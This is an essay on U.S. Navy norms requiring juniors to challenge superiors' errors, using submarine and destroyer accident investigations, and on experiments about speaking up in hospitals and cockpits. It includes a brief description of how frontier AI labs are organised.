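# Forceful backup and questioning attitude: the naval duty to challenge superiors and how AI labs treat staff who raise safety concerns

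## What a questioning attitude and forceful backup require

A questioning attitude and forceful backup are two principles that the United States Navy teaches to the sailors who run its nuclear reactors and to many other sailors. They require everyone at work aboard a ship, however junior, to look for signs that something is wrong and to tell whoever is making the mistake, even if it is an officer who has just given an order. The question of who may challenge whom has since come up at companies that build artificial intelligence. Since 2023, managers at some of them have overruled employees who raised safety concerns, and some of those employees have resigned, gone public or lost their jobs.

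A ship at sea runs day and night, so the crew works in shifts, which the Navy calls watches. The people on duty together form a watch team. On a nuclear submarine, part of the team steers and navigates from the control room while others run the reactor and engines farther back. An officer leads each group, and enlisted sailors, many of them in their early twenties, read the instruments and work the controls. The commanding officer (the captain) is responsible for the whole ship, even while asleep.

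### The two duties

The shortest official wording comes from the Chief of Naval Air Training's *Principles of Operational Excellence*, a one-page list from the command that trains Navy pilots. It describes a questioning attitude as "Speak up, ask, investigate when you sense or know something is not right," and forceful backup as "Speak up, ask and act when you know something is wrong." A hunch is enough to oblige a sailor to ask and investigate, while the duty to act begins when the sailor knows something is wrong.

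Veterans of the nuclear side set a lower threshold for backup. Derek Meier, who learned to operate reactors in the Navy and now trains power plant staff, writes in Power Magazine's *Principles-Based Operations* that anyone who knows *or suspects* a problem must say so and may force the matter. That seems the better rule for a reactor, where a junior operator who waits to be certain may wait too long. Meier also requires supervisors to hear the concern with an open mind and make sure everyone agrees it has been dealt with before work goes on.

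A questioning attitude is mostly a habit of anticipating problems. In *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, retired Navy commander Dave Burnham lists the questions a crew member should ask about every operation: what is the worst that could happen, what is most likely to go wrong, what would the first signs look like, and what will I do then? Meier adds the vaguer feeling that something is off, even outside one's own job. The Navy's leadership has endorsed this attitude in general terms. A U.S. Navy values statement calls for it because the most junior teammate may have the best idea. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of the Navy's nuclear program, said the program expects people at any level to raise concerns and takes gut feelings seriously.

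Forceful backup differs from an ordinary open-door policy because the duty lasts until somebody corrects the error or answers the concern. A sailor who mentions a problem once, gets brushed off and goes back to work has not yet fulfilled that duty.

### What a challenge rests on

The Navy teaches these norms as part of a set. Burnham counts six "pillars". Meier recalls in Power Magazine that a chief petty officer drilled seven "watchstanding principles" into new students, and the naval air list has a slightly different seven. Every version includes integrity, level of knowledge, procedural compliance and some form of formality. Each has a specific use when a junior has to contradict a senior.

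The first requirement is level of knowledge, because a sailor can't spot a wrong gauge reading without knowing what the gauge should read. Meier says that newcomers to a ship, however senior, got little respect until they qualified on that ship's plant. Burnham describes regular testing in which sailors who fall short lose a qualification until they have learned what they were missing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, new submarine officers spent about a year on reactor theory and practice, then ten weeks learning the rest of the boat. Knowledge also makes it easier to speak up. Meier observes that few people will risk looking dumb in front of their peers, and people who know the plant run less of that risk.

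Procedural compliance gives a junior who objects a written standard that both sides can check. Without one, a petty officer is setting personal judgment against a lieutenant's, and will usually lose. Burnham says that nobody could depart from a written procedure without formal approval, and that a suspect procedure went up for review. Meier explains why quiet workarounds do harm even when they succeed. An operator finds a shortcut and, without telling anyone in charge, teaches it to a second operator, who invents another. After a while nobody on the shift can say what "right" looks like, so a questioner has no baseline for spotting what is wrong.

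Formality applies to how sailors speak. They use set phrases, and before touching a control they read the order back word for word so that the person who gave it can catch a mistake. Burnham adds that nobody gives orders in hushed tones, because the people nearby need to hear them in order to intervene. Everyone in the room can therefore check an order, even if it was not addressed to them. Meier has since worked at plants where one piece of equipment goes by several names. Challenging an order about a valve is hard when it is unclear which valve is meant.

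Integrity matters because sailors must sometimes report their own errors. Thomas Eccles, a retired rear admiral, defines it in *A Culture of Safety* (2014) as "rigid adherence to a code of behavior". He contrasts such virtues with the dangers of ignorance, arrogance and complacency. Sailors who challenge someone are more likely to meet arrogance in that person than ignorance or complacency.

### One exchange, step by step

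In an invented example, a submarine is cruising at 300 feet where the chart shows 1,200 feet of water. The officer of the deck, who runs the control room during the watch, orders the ship down to 500 feet. A young petty officer at the navigation plot takes a sounding, a sonar measurement of the water beneath the keel. It should be 900 feet, but it is 250. If the reading is right, the water is only 550 feet deep, and the ordered depth would leave 50 feet under the keel.

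She says, loudly enough for everyone in the room to hear, that the sounding is 250 feet and the chart shows 900. She gives both numbers because neither alone shows the contradiction. She does not ask the officer whether he is sure about the depth, because he could just answer "yes".

Then she recommends staying near 300 feet and slowing down until they have checked the ship's position. A recommendation gives the officer an easy way to agree, since following it would delay him by only a few minutes.

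He dismisses it, saying that the depth sounder gave bad readings yesterday and the ship is behind schedule. He might be right about the instrument, but he hasn't checked the reading. In most workplaces the conversation would end there, and the junior person would feel that she had done her part.

She takes another sounding. The ship is now at 320 feet and the instrument shows 180 feet of water below it, so the total depth has shrunk to 500 feet. She tells the captain that the bottom is rising and the ordered depth would put the keel on it. She adds that the sounding is below the minimum in his standing orders, and recommends stopping the descent now. She has brought new evidence and a written limit, and has narrowed her request to one action.

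If the officer still dismisses her warning, her next step depends on how much time is left. If there are minutes, she calls the captain and tells the officer she is doing so. When only seconds remain, she calls out to stop the descent, and the sailor at the controls, who has heard both readings spoken aloud, levels off. How far a junior may act without an order depends on the ship's written rules. Levelling off is at least easy to defend, because the officer can quickly reverse it and the ship loses only a little time if she is wrong.

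### What the superior owes, and who decides

The officer could have ended the episode at the start by ordering a second sounding. In Meier's account, the supervisor's duty in return is to evaluate the concern, explain why it is or is not correct, and say how to proceed. If the question shows that the junior does not understand the equipment, the supervisor addresses that later, in training, and never uses it to belittle the concern at the time. Meier warns that a supervisor may have to answer hundreds of questions that point to no real problem before one exposes a serious one. If a manager holds false alarms against people, they will soon raise fewer concerns, including valid ones.

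The captain still makes the final decision after a challenge. Meier says plainly that forceful backup does not excuse insubordination. Defense.info's *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (2026), written for naval officers about the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, urges leaders to encourage hard questions and value dissent, but leaves it to the commander to accept whatever risk remains. The petty officer therefore has a right to an answer from someone who has understood her point, even though the captain doesn't have to agree with her. If the captain hears both soundings and still decides to go deeper, the captain is responsible for the result.

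That is in some tension with another submarine custom. Retired Admiral Kinnaird McKee told a U.S. Naval Institute author that when people see any sign that an officer is getting things wrong, work comes to "all stop" until the officer proves otherwise. The two customs are compatible if stopping work takes less authority than proceeding. Almost anyone can call a pause, but only someone in command can go ahead over an unresolved objection, and that person should have reasons. Naval Reactors, the headquarters of the nuclear program, built this difference into its rules. As of 2003, its representative at a work site had stop authority, the recognized right to halt a job, and if a representative ordered a training reactor shut down, it could restart only with the agreement of the admiral in charge. Crews do not always follow the all-stop custom, as the grounding of USS Connecticut in 2021 showed.

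### Rickover and the upward flow of bad news

Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The norms grew out of his ideas about responsibility, which he thought could belong only to individuals. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which Rickover argued that when responsibility is shared, nobody is responsible. NASA's joint study of Naval Reactors with the Navy (2003) quotes him on responsibility: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." On that view, a sailor who sees an error and keeps quiet because an officer is in charge is still answerable for it, along with the officer.

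In *Administering A Large Military Development Project*, a speech to the Naval Postgraduate School, Rickover (1954) held that free discussion needs an atmosphere without any hint of authority "or even respect". His headquarters staff wore civilian clothes so that an ensign who was the expert on materials could argue with a captain who was not. He also said that people higher in an organization tend to be more open to new ideas, and that the problem is reaching them.

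Rickover responded by having people report directly to him. The 1979 article describes regular reports from key people throughout the program, who had to explain in plain English what problems they had found, what they were doing about them and what help they needed from him. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) adds that his representatives in shipyards and factories, known as "Rickover's spies", sent him weekly letters that only he was meant to read.

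His successors made this routine. In 2003, NASA found that about 40 people reported directly to the admiral. Heads of field offices and of the main contractors spoke with him privately at least every two weeks, and captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter, or monthly while their ships were in maintenance. Captains had to report serious incidents directly to him, and he also received copies of reports on much smaller events. When government auditors read about 1,700 reports from the program's land-based reactors in 1991, most concerned minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires. The program wanted people to report small problems regularly so that they would have practice when something larger broke.

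The same foreword, by a submarine officer who knew and admired Rickover, says that he ruled through fear and invective, that there was "only one ultimate authority", and that anyone slow to grasp this was likely to be out of a job. This conflicts with the talk of free discussion. Most likely, bad news about a pump or a weld reached him because hiding it was more dangerous than reporting it, and because he had other ways of finding out. That is good evidence that his reporting lines worked, but much weaker evidence that a subordinate could safely tell Rickover that he himself was wrong.

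Later directors seem to have asked for disagreement more sincerely. Bowman told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable when he received an important decision without differing opinions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted in 2003 that when no minority view appeared, Naval Reactors expected its managers to do the critical examination themselves. At NASA, by contrast, staff had trouble getting dissenting opinions up the hierarchy even though the agency ran an anonymous safety reporting system, so a reporting channel alone is evidently not enough.

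The program had by then operated for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. CAIB attributed that record partly to design and partly to relentless training, so it should not be credited to forceful backup. NASA pointed out that the plants give operators time to respond to trouble and to back each other up. Forceful backup depends on that time, because a crew needs a few minutes to correct an officer.

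### Backup, escalation, dissent and whistleblowing

A questioning attitude and forceful backup differ in timing, audience and subject, though people often use the terms loosely, as if both meant "speaking up".

| | When | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful backup | While the error is happening | The person making it, in front of the team | A particular order, reading or action |
| Escalation | Once that person has failed to resolve it | Someone with more authority in the same organization | The same unresolved concern |
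| Formal dissent | Usually before a decision takes effect, over days or weeks | The decision-maker, in writing | A technical judgment or a policy |
| Whistleblowing | Often after other routes have failed or look hopeless | A formal reporting channel, a regulator, a legislature or the public | A danger or wrongdoing, sometimes including how managers handled it |

The petty officer's two warnings to the officer of the deck were backup, and her call to the captain was escalation. The best naval example of formal dissent comes from headquarters, where NASA traced how a technical decision was made. An engineer drafted a letter and sent it to every colleague whose field it touched, with a pink copy for the admiral. Each reviewer had to be satisfied about both their own specialty and the action as a whole. An objector first tried to settle the matter with the author, then through their section heads.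 If that failed, the objector wrote a dissent, and the admiral discussed it alongside the proposal before deciding or ordering more study. The reactor safety section took part on the same terms as the others and had no veto. Rickover favored written argument because, in his words, "Weaknesses overlooked in oral discussion become painfully obvious on the written page." Writing also leaves a record of who objected and why, which a shouted warning in a control room may not.

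Backup assumes that both people want the same thing, as the petty officer and the lieutenant both want to avoid hitting the bottom. A whistleblower often no longer believes that the people in charge share their goal, or thinks that outsiders have a right to know regardless of what those people intend. The law therefore matters more in whistleblowing. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. One worry can pass through all four stages, and an organization can handle the early ones well and the last one badly, or the other way round.

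### Inside a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their researchers and engineers design a model and write the code that trains it. Training runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model until it predicts text well. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. Other staff run the computers, build products, guard the model against theft or deal with governments. Safety teams study how to keep models under human control. They also test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for tendencies such as deceiving users. Some labs bring in third-party evaluators, outside organizations that run their own tests.

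Team leads decide on small experiments among themselves. Senior research managers and the chief executive normally decide on large training runs, because these use so much computing power. Before a release, safety and security staff report their findings, product managers plan a date, and executives decide whether to release the model, generally under a safety framework that the company wrote for itself. A board of directors or a parent company oversees the executives but seldom follows the daily work.

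A junior employee can usually see their own team's code and results and a good deal of internal discussion, and can often use a model months before the public does. Other teams' test results may be restricted, and legal advice, board discussions and the commercial reasons for a launch date mostly stay with senior people. Specialists also disagree about what a worrying test result means, so there is often no agreed limit to cite. The petty officer had the sounding, the chart and the standing orders in front of her and heard the officer give the order, whereas a junior engineer uneasy about a release may have only one test result and may learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

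## Where the norm failed aboard submarines

On 2 October 2021, the nuclear attack submarine USS Connecticut ran into an underwater mountain in the Indo-Pacific. The impact injured eleven sailors and put the submarine out of service for an extended period. Rear Admiral Christopher Cavanaugh (2021), in *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, judged that a grounding at that speed and depth could have killed people or sunk the submarine. No chart showed the mountain, but 48 minutes before the impact a sailor had pointed out that the depth readings no longer matched the chart.

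The rules already required sailors to speak up. Navy regulations made the executive officer, the second in command, responsible for giving the captain forceful backup. The quartermaster of the watch, the enlisted sailor who tracks the ship's position, had to alert the officer of the deck, the navigator and the assistant navigator, in that order, whenever he doubted that the ship was safe. He also had to report any sounding that disagreed with the chart, defined in water shallower than 1,000 fathoms (6,000 feet) as a difference of more than 10%. The captain's "safe operating envelope" listed the speeds and depths that the officer of the deck could use without asking. It included a "red sounding", a minimum depth of water under the keel at which that officer had to act at once.

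### A route with the hazards left off

The day before, the captain, Commander Cameron Aljilani, met his senior people to plan a run toward Okinawa for a humanitarian evacuation. Cavanaugh names eight people at the meeting, but not the navigator. Afterwards the assistant navigator, a senior enlisted man and the most experienced navigator aboard, told the watch team to draw a temporary route in the electronic chart system. Amending the approved navigation plan would have triggered the software's full hazard checks and a formal review. A temporary route skipped both unless the ship had its own procedure for checking such routes, and Connecticut had none. Aljilani approved the route verbally without examining it in detail.

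The route crossed unsurveyed stretches of sea floor. The chart system could shade those areas, and the navigator's standing orders required the crew to keep the shading on. The assistant navigator knew about the shading but did not use it, because a message from the task force had led him to think the soundings were "excellent". The captain and the navigator did not know that the system held information on survey quality. Aljilani also believed that the crew was using a better kind of chart, which did not exist for that area.

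At least ten charted hazards near the grounding site went unmarked, including two charted depths shallower than the submarine's maximum permitted depth. Aljilani told investigators that he expected the officer of the deck to steer around such hazards. The officer of the deck, who was the ship's engineer, said he typically expected hazards to be marked as "stay out" areas in the approved plan. Either man could have discovered the misunderstanding by asking the other.

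Marking the hazards would have shown everyone that the ship was entering restricted waters, although the mountain would still have been missing from the chart. In restricted waters, the rules called for extra people in the control room to watch the navigation, and they might well have caught what the quartermaster missed.

The speed agreed at the planning meeting was 16 knots. The captain later raised it without consulting the operations officer, whom the squadron had lent to the ship because its planning was weak. Cavanaugh's analysis of the depth sounders uses a speed of 24 knots.

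### The last five hours

The watch section had taken over at 23:30 Greenwich time, the time the ship's logs use, for an eight-hour watch. At 1:15, 1:45 and 2:00 the quartermaster tried to take a sounding and got none. He did not follow the captain's standing orders for lost soundings. People aboard thought the sounder worked poorly above 16 knots, although the Navy's technical manual rated it to work normally at 24 knots with up to 1,400 fathoms of water below. They no longer found lost soundings odd. The executive officer was standing in for the captain until 3:23, and he neither questioned the route nor noticed the watch team's errors.

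Someone then marked a hazard on the electronic chart with a red "stay out" area. At 4:24, a little under two hours before impact, the assistant navigator ordered the quartermaster to delete it, and the quartermaster did. Cavanaugh called this the assistant navigator's most egregious failure, because the officer of the deck would have had to call up the extra people if the marking had stayed. The officer of the deck had also not told the captain about the hazard.

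Cavanaugh originally found that the assistant navigator gave no reason for the order. A month later the U.S. Navy's Seventh Fleet amended that finding to add that the assistant navigator recalled the quartermaster putting the area in the wrong layer of the chart display, while the quartermaster could not remember any reason. The explanation seems to have come out at a disciplinary hearing, so it may be self-serving. If it is true, the order was a routine correction that nobody finished, because the assistant navigator never checked that the area went back in the right place and did not alert the captain or the navigator. A junior sailor would not have needed much courage to ask where the area should go instead.

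The watch team showed a questioning attitude about an hour before the grounding, when it found significant errors in the safe operating envelope. The captain approved a corrected envelope without involving the navigator, and the ship kept its speed. Cavanaugh thought the captain or the officer of the deck should have slowed down and reassessed the whole voyage plan. If the envelope was wrong, other parts of the plan might be too.

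From 5:18 to 5:40 the recorded depth trace disagreed with the chart. At 5:30 the quartermaster took a sounding, saw the discrepancy and reported it to the officer of the deck, as the rules required. Neither of them checked how the readings had been changing. The watch team consulted the assistant navigator, who did not work out the cause. The quartermaster told investigators that he then got three soundings in a row that agreed with the chart, and reported this at 5:35. This second report removed the reason for concern that his first had given, but he had logged none of the three soundings, and the trace still disagreed with the chart at that time.

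Later the trace showed the bottom rising fast. The officer of the deck asked whether the sounder had "spiked", or given a false reading. He had some reason to ask, because both depth sounders had a history of faults and the digital display showed a large, steady depth with no alarm while the trace climbed. He did not report the discrepancy to the captain.

At 6:16 the quartermaster and an off-duty navigation supervisor who had come into the control room discussed another sounding with the officer of the deck. The quartermaster argued for switching the sounder to a less stealthy mode because the trace had faded until it was barely visible. The officer of the deck later said he meant to call the captain for permission, though the standing orders did not require it. The soundings worried him, but he saw no need for aggressive action and did not consider slowing down. He was bringing the submarine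 up at an angle of only one degree because the crew was finishing a ship-wide cleaning. The sailor supervising depth control didn't know that anyone was worried about the bottom.

Connecticut struck at about 6:18. At 24 knots a submarine covers roughly 800 yards a minute, so Connecticut traveled about 1,600 yards during a two-minute conversation.

### Noticing without pressing

People aboard Connecticut marked a hazard, found errors in the operating limits, reported a bad sounding and asked for a better one. But no sailor told a superior to slow down and was refused. The quartermaster came closest when he argued for another sounding, but he was asking for more information while the ship continued at speed. Cavanaugh faulted him because at several points he should have formally recommended a lower speed, a shallower depth and the other sounder mode, and he never did.

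The warnings were vague and faded when someone offered a plausible explanation, such as a faulty sounder, so the remedy does not lie with the seniors alone, as it would if they had been silencing clear warnings. The poor plan put the ship in danger and also took up the attention of the quartermaster, the person best placed to notice. He had been busy steering the team clear of hazards that the planners had left unmarked, and Cavanaugh thought this kept him from watching the depth sounder properly.

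Rank probably still played a part. The quartermaster had been aboard for five months. The assistant navigator was far senior to him in the same specialty, had prepared the plan with him and gave him orders about the chart. Cavanaugh wrote that the quartermaster's failures were "indicative of the environment in which he was trained and developed". He blamed that environment partly on the chief of the boat, the captain's senior enlisted adviser, who "failed to facilitate a questioning attitude among watchstanders".

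Cavanaugh did not pursue that point far. His team reviewed climate surveys and a culture workshop that pointed to possible problems on board, as well as the crew's tense relationship with its squadron. He decided that these had not caused the grounding and left them out of his findings. That decision is hard to reconcile with his criticism of the chief of the boat. The best evidence on why the quartermaster stopped where he did would be sailors' answers about whether they felt able to speak up, which have not been made public.

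The squadron had plenty of warning about the ship. In February 2021 it sent Aljilani a letter about the command's overall performance and its "reluctance to accept feedback". In April the submarine hit a pier in San Diego after a different officer of the deck recognized the danger but failed to act decisively. The crew then paused normal work for a safety stand-down, with retraining on danger recognition and communication. The squadron commander called the accident an anomaly and certified the ship's navigation as safe, one day before handing over command.

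In an August test, evaluators fed the crew false abnormal soundings. They graded the response satisfactory but noted that the sailors "did not fully investigate" why the readings were abnormal. Two months later, the crew also failed to fully investigate real abnormal soundings. Cavanaugh concluded that the crew met standards during inspections but let them slip in between.

The Navy also let captains have an operational safety officer independently check whether a plan was working and tell them when it was not. The check was optional, and Aljilani did not want it.

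### Punishing the quartermaster

Cavanaugh recommended discipline for six people: the captain, the executive officer, the navigator, the assistant navigator, the officer of the deck and, for dereliction of duty, the quartermaster. In November 2021 Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the commander of the Seventh Fleet, held hearings for the first five, gave each a punitive letter of reprimand and removed them from their jobs. He also removed the chief of the boat. Thomas passed the quartermaster's case to the Pacific submarine force, which left any further discipline to the squadron's discretion. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Final Endorsement* (2022) marks the recommendation "Complete" but does not give the outcome, so the quartermaster may have been punished, counseled or neither.

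The case for punishing the quartermaster follows from Rickover's view that a sailor who sees an error and stays quiet shares the responsibility. If forceful backup is a duty, failing at it must have some consequence, or juniors may treat it as optional. But the quartermaster was also one of the few people who spoke up. He reported a bad sounding and argued for a better one, yet Cavanaugh recommended the same charge for him as for the executive officer, who was asleep when the ship struck. A sailor reading the report could conclude that raising a concern without pressing it is the worst choice, because it proves that he knew about the problem. Some sailors would respond by pressing harder, and others by hiding what they had noticed. On balance, more training seems a better response than punishment, because the quartermaster was junior and the investigator himself blamed his training.

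In its final endorsement, the fleet also added the squadron commander to the list of those who had missed an opportunity after the pier accident, and promised administrative action against him. It listed 28 corrective actions and gave captains a rule for weighing safety against schedules: "if there is a doubt, there is no doubt". By autumn 2022, the submarine force had revised its operations manual and changed its training, according to the U.S. Navy's *SUBFOR Newsletter* (2022).

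Outsiders cannot easily judge how far up the chain of command the blame should go. Military Times' *Before the submarine Connecticut and its crew collided with an undersea mountain* (2022) reported that the Navy had blacked out the whole section on risk management, and another on the accountability of the submarine group commanding Connecticut at the time. The public version therefore covers what sailors did wrong in much more detail than what their superiors ashore did.

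### USS Greeneville and the Ehime Maru

Twenty years earlier, on 9 February 2001, the crew of the submarine USS Greeneville was demonstrating the vessel to civilian guests nine miles south of Oahu. Its captain, Commander Scott Waddle, ordered an emergency surfacing, in which compressed air empties the ballast tanks and the submarine rises rapidly. The submarine struck the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing and training ship, from below, and the ship sank within minutes. Nine people aboard the ship died, including four high school students.

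The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents. Its report, *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville*, puts the probable cause down to Waddle's decision to surface and to poor communication among Waddle, the officer of the deck, the sonar supervisor and the fire control technician. The technician's job was to estimate other ships' positions and headings from sonar bearings.

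That technician, Petty Officer Patrick Seacrest, had the most important information, a display showing the Ehime Maru about 4,000 yards away and closing, but he did not report it. Waddle then looked through the periscope and saw no ship. The quartermaster on Connecticut at least reported one discrepancy before it faded from attention, but Seacrest removed his by changing his own estimate to about 9,000 yards to fit what the captain had seen. He seems to have acted in good faith, assuming that a captain at the periscope knew better than a computer.

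Rear Admiral Charles Griffiths, who led the Navy's first investigation, testified that the officers used the periscope for only about 80 seconds when they should have scanned for several minutes. Marine Link reported that Griffiths surmised Waddle was hurrying because the submarine was behind schedule. A screen that repeated the sonar picture was also broken, and a trainee was operating one of the sonars while the senior operator who should have been supervising him was acting as a tour guide.

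Griffiths also testified that the executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Gerald Pfeifer, had been uneasy about the pace but had not told Waddle. Captain Robert Brandhuber, chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force, was aboard as host to the guests. Marine Link's *USS Greeneville* (2001) noted that he outranked Waddle, but he did not intervene either. The U.S. Navy's court of inquiry considered naming Brandhuber and Seacrest as parties, which would have made them formal subjects of the proceedings alongside Waddle, Pfeifer and the officer of the deck.

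Seacrest gave two accounts of why he said nothing. He first told investigators that visitors had stood between him and the chart on which he plotted other ships. At the inquiry he said that they had not really stopped him, and he took much of the blame himself. Jay Fidell, a commentator in PBS's *Court of Inquiry U.S.S. Greeneville*, had expected his testimony to implicate Waddle. The accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and Seacrest had reasons to tell the story more than one way, since he was giving evidence about his own conduct in a disaster.

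Brandhuber's silence is harder to explain by fear. He outranked the captain, had no reason to fear reprisal from him, and would have risked little more than some awkwardness in front of guests by asking for a longer look. Evidently, respect for another officer's command or confidence in a well-regarded captain can keep a senior person quiet too. Protecting juniors from retaliation is worth doing, but it would not have changed what Brandhuber did.

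### Cheating on nuclear exams

To challenge a superior, a sailor first needs knowledge, which the Navy certifies by exam. In February 2014, Navy leaders announced that sailors at the nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on the exam that qualified them to supervise and instruct students on the training reactors. They first estimated that 20 to 30 people were involved. By August, the Associated Press reported, the Navy had implicated 78 enlisted sailors and was expelling at least 34 of them. The cheating went back to at least 2007.

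The cheating at Charleston came out because a sailor who was offered the answers refused them and told superiors. Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion, said that officers at the site had apparently not known. If so, the people who tolerated the cheating for seven years were the sailors who shared the answers and anyone who heard about them and kept quiet. In another case, in 2011, the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS Memphis after finding that about a tenth of the crew had taken part in cheating on training exams.

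Those sailors had to report friends for something that many people around them treated as normal, but they had months to do it, and none of them had to contradict an officer in a crisis. Reporting worked once somebody tried it, which makes the seven years look worse. The program's tradition of sending bad news upward worked well for blown fuses and loose wires, as its incident reports show, but much less well for news that would end a shipmate's career. The cheating also weakened later challenges, because a supervisor who has memorized an answer key is less likely to recognize a wrong reading or a good question from a student.

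### The same pattern on surface ships

The Naval Safety Command, which collects lessons from accidents across the fleet, issued a dispatch about bridge teams in 2025. The dispatch appears in the command's *SA and SSIR Summary List* as SA 25-32, *Bridge Resource Management*, a term for how the people steering a ship share information and check one another.

A decision to overrule subordinates can look reasonable, as it did aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The ship was due to enter a busy shipping lane near Singapore at 5:00 on the morning of 21 August 2017. Following Seas' *Monday Minute* (2017), which summarizes the Navy's review, says the executive officer and the navigator recommended having the sea and anchor detail, a larger team for tight waters, in place by then. The captain delayed it until 6:00 because he wanted the crew to get more rest and did not want people working on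 deck in the dark, where they might fall overboard. To make up for the smaller team, he stayed on the bridge from 1:15 onward. At 5:24 the McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

The captain had heard the recommendation and had sensible reasons for his answer, which is most of what the norm requires of a superior. Fatigue was also a real danger. But nobody seems to have tried again with a compromise, such as calling up a few key people at 5:00 and letting the rest sleep. In the cases on record, this second attempt is the part of forceful backup that is missing.

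### Why the record leans toward failure

All these accounts exist because something went badly wrong. The Navy investigates collisions and groundings, but when a quartermaster says the water is too shallow and the officer slows down, the ship carries on and nobody convenes an inquiry, though someone might write a line in a log.

This limits the investigations' value as evidence of how well the norm works. Suppose juniors challenge 95 of every 100 dangerous errors, and every challenge succeeds. Only the other five errors can cause an accident, and investigators will find that juniors stayed silent before each one. They would find the same silence if juniors challenged only five of every 100 errors, so reports about sailors who failed to speak are compatible with either rate. The reports are much better evidence of how sailors come to stay silent, for instance when a technician adjusts his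 numbers to match what his captain saw.

The same filter distorts how superiors' decisions look. Officers overrule many concerns that turn out to be groundless, and those decisions go unrecorded. The McCain captain's choice to let people sleep would have looked considerate if the ship had reached port safely. An outsider who reads only accident reports will overestimate the danger of overruling a subordinate.

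Near misses should be useful evidence, because they involve real danger but don't end in disaster. The U.S. Navy investigated one between the warships USS Momsen and USS Harpers Ferry. A helmsman confused by an order is supposed to announce "Orders to the helm", but investigators could not establish whether anyone steering the Harpers Ferry had done so. Spoken challenges are hard to confirm afterwards, even when people look for them.

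Witnesses have reasons to be careful as well. During the Connecticut interviews, Cavanaugh's team advised nine people of their rights because they might face punishment. People in that position have little incentive to volunteer that they had doubts and kept quiet. The Navy ran a separate safety investigation at the same time, but its board did not share its privileged witness statements with Cavanaugh. Witnesses may have explained more frankly in those statements why people stayed quiet, but the statements are not public. To learn how often juniors speak up, and how often it helps, researchers would have to observe crews before anything has gone wrong, which is easiest in a simulator.

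## Experiments on challenging a superior's error

Researchers can plant an error in a simulated exercise, have a senior person insist on it, and count how many subordinates object. Most of this work comes from hospitals, where juniors and seniors work in the same room and a patient can die within minutes, but the best accident data come from airlines.

People who cite these studies often confuse three outcomes: whether people say they would speak up, what they do in a staged emergency, and whether there are fewer real accidents. Navies and hospitals care about the last, which is by far the hardest to study.

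### What people say they would do

Surveys show that silence is common. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (2024) covered healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 who had worked in clinics or hospitals, 88.3% had worried about a patient's safety in the previous month, and 68.9% said they had prevented a colleague's error. More than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. Nobody checked these answers, and people probably remember the errors they prevented better than the times they stayed silent.

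Other surveys use invented cases. *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* (2025) asked 81 trainees to imagine seeing a colleague accidentally break sterile technique. Two-thirds were likely to raise it with a nurse, but only 56.8% with an attending radiologist (a fully qualified senior). The paper attributes this to hierarchy, but rank can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for a fellow resident was about as low, at 55.7%.

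In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether nurses behave as nurses predict they would. A caller calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order. The pills were sugar, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received any. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 21 of the 22 went to give the dose. At another hospital, 31 of 33 nurses and student nurses who only read about the situation said they would refuse.

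The two groups are not fully comparable, because they were different people and most of the second group were students with no impatient doctor on the line. More importantly, interviews afterwards showed that about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, so courage would not have helped them. The rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, much as the technician on USS Greeneville assumed that his captain's periscope observations were right.

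Hofling also tested only one set of conditions, so his experiment cannot show why the nurses complied. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a real physician and ordered an overdose of Valium. The nurses knew the drug well and could talk to colleagues, and only two prepared to give the overdose. Because Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues at once, nobody can say which change mattered most. The drug's familiarity seems a likely explanation, because a nurse who knows Valium can recognize a dangerous dose without relying on the label.

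### What cockpit recordings show

Airliners carry voice recorders, so investigators can hear what a junior pilot said in the minutes before a crash. NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the board had found the crew at least partly responsible. Investigators counted 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers, who are second in command, made 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the unchallenged mistake was one the board had named as a cause of the accident.

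Crews let bad tactical decisions pass much more often than procedural errors. The board listed 28 of the 51 decisions as unchallenged, but only 11 of the 73 errors. Most of those 28 decisions were failures to act, such as a captain not breaking off a poor approach to try again. A first officer who points out a forgotten switch is plainly right, but telling a captain to abandon a landing questions his judgment. There is also no obvious moment to object to inaction, so a first officer can keep waiting a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. The officers on USS Connecticut made the same kind of error when they did not slow down.

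The recordings could not show whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing. Like the submarine inquiries, the study also leaves out cases in which a challenge worked.

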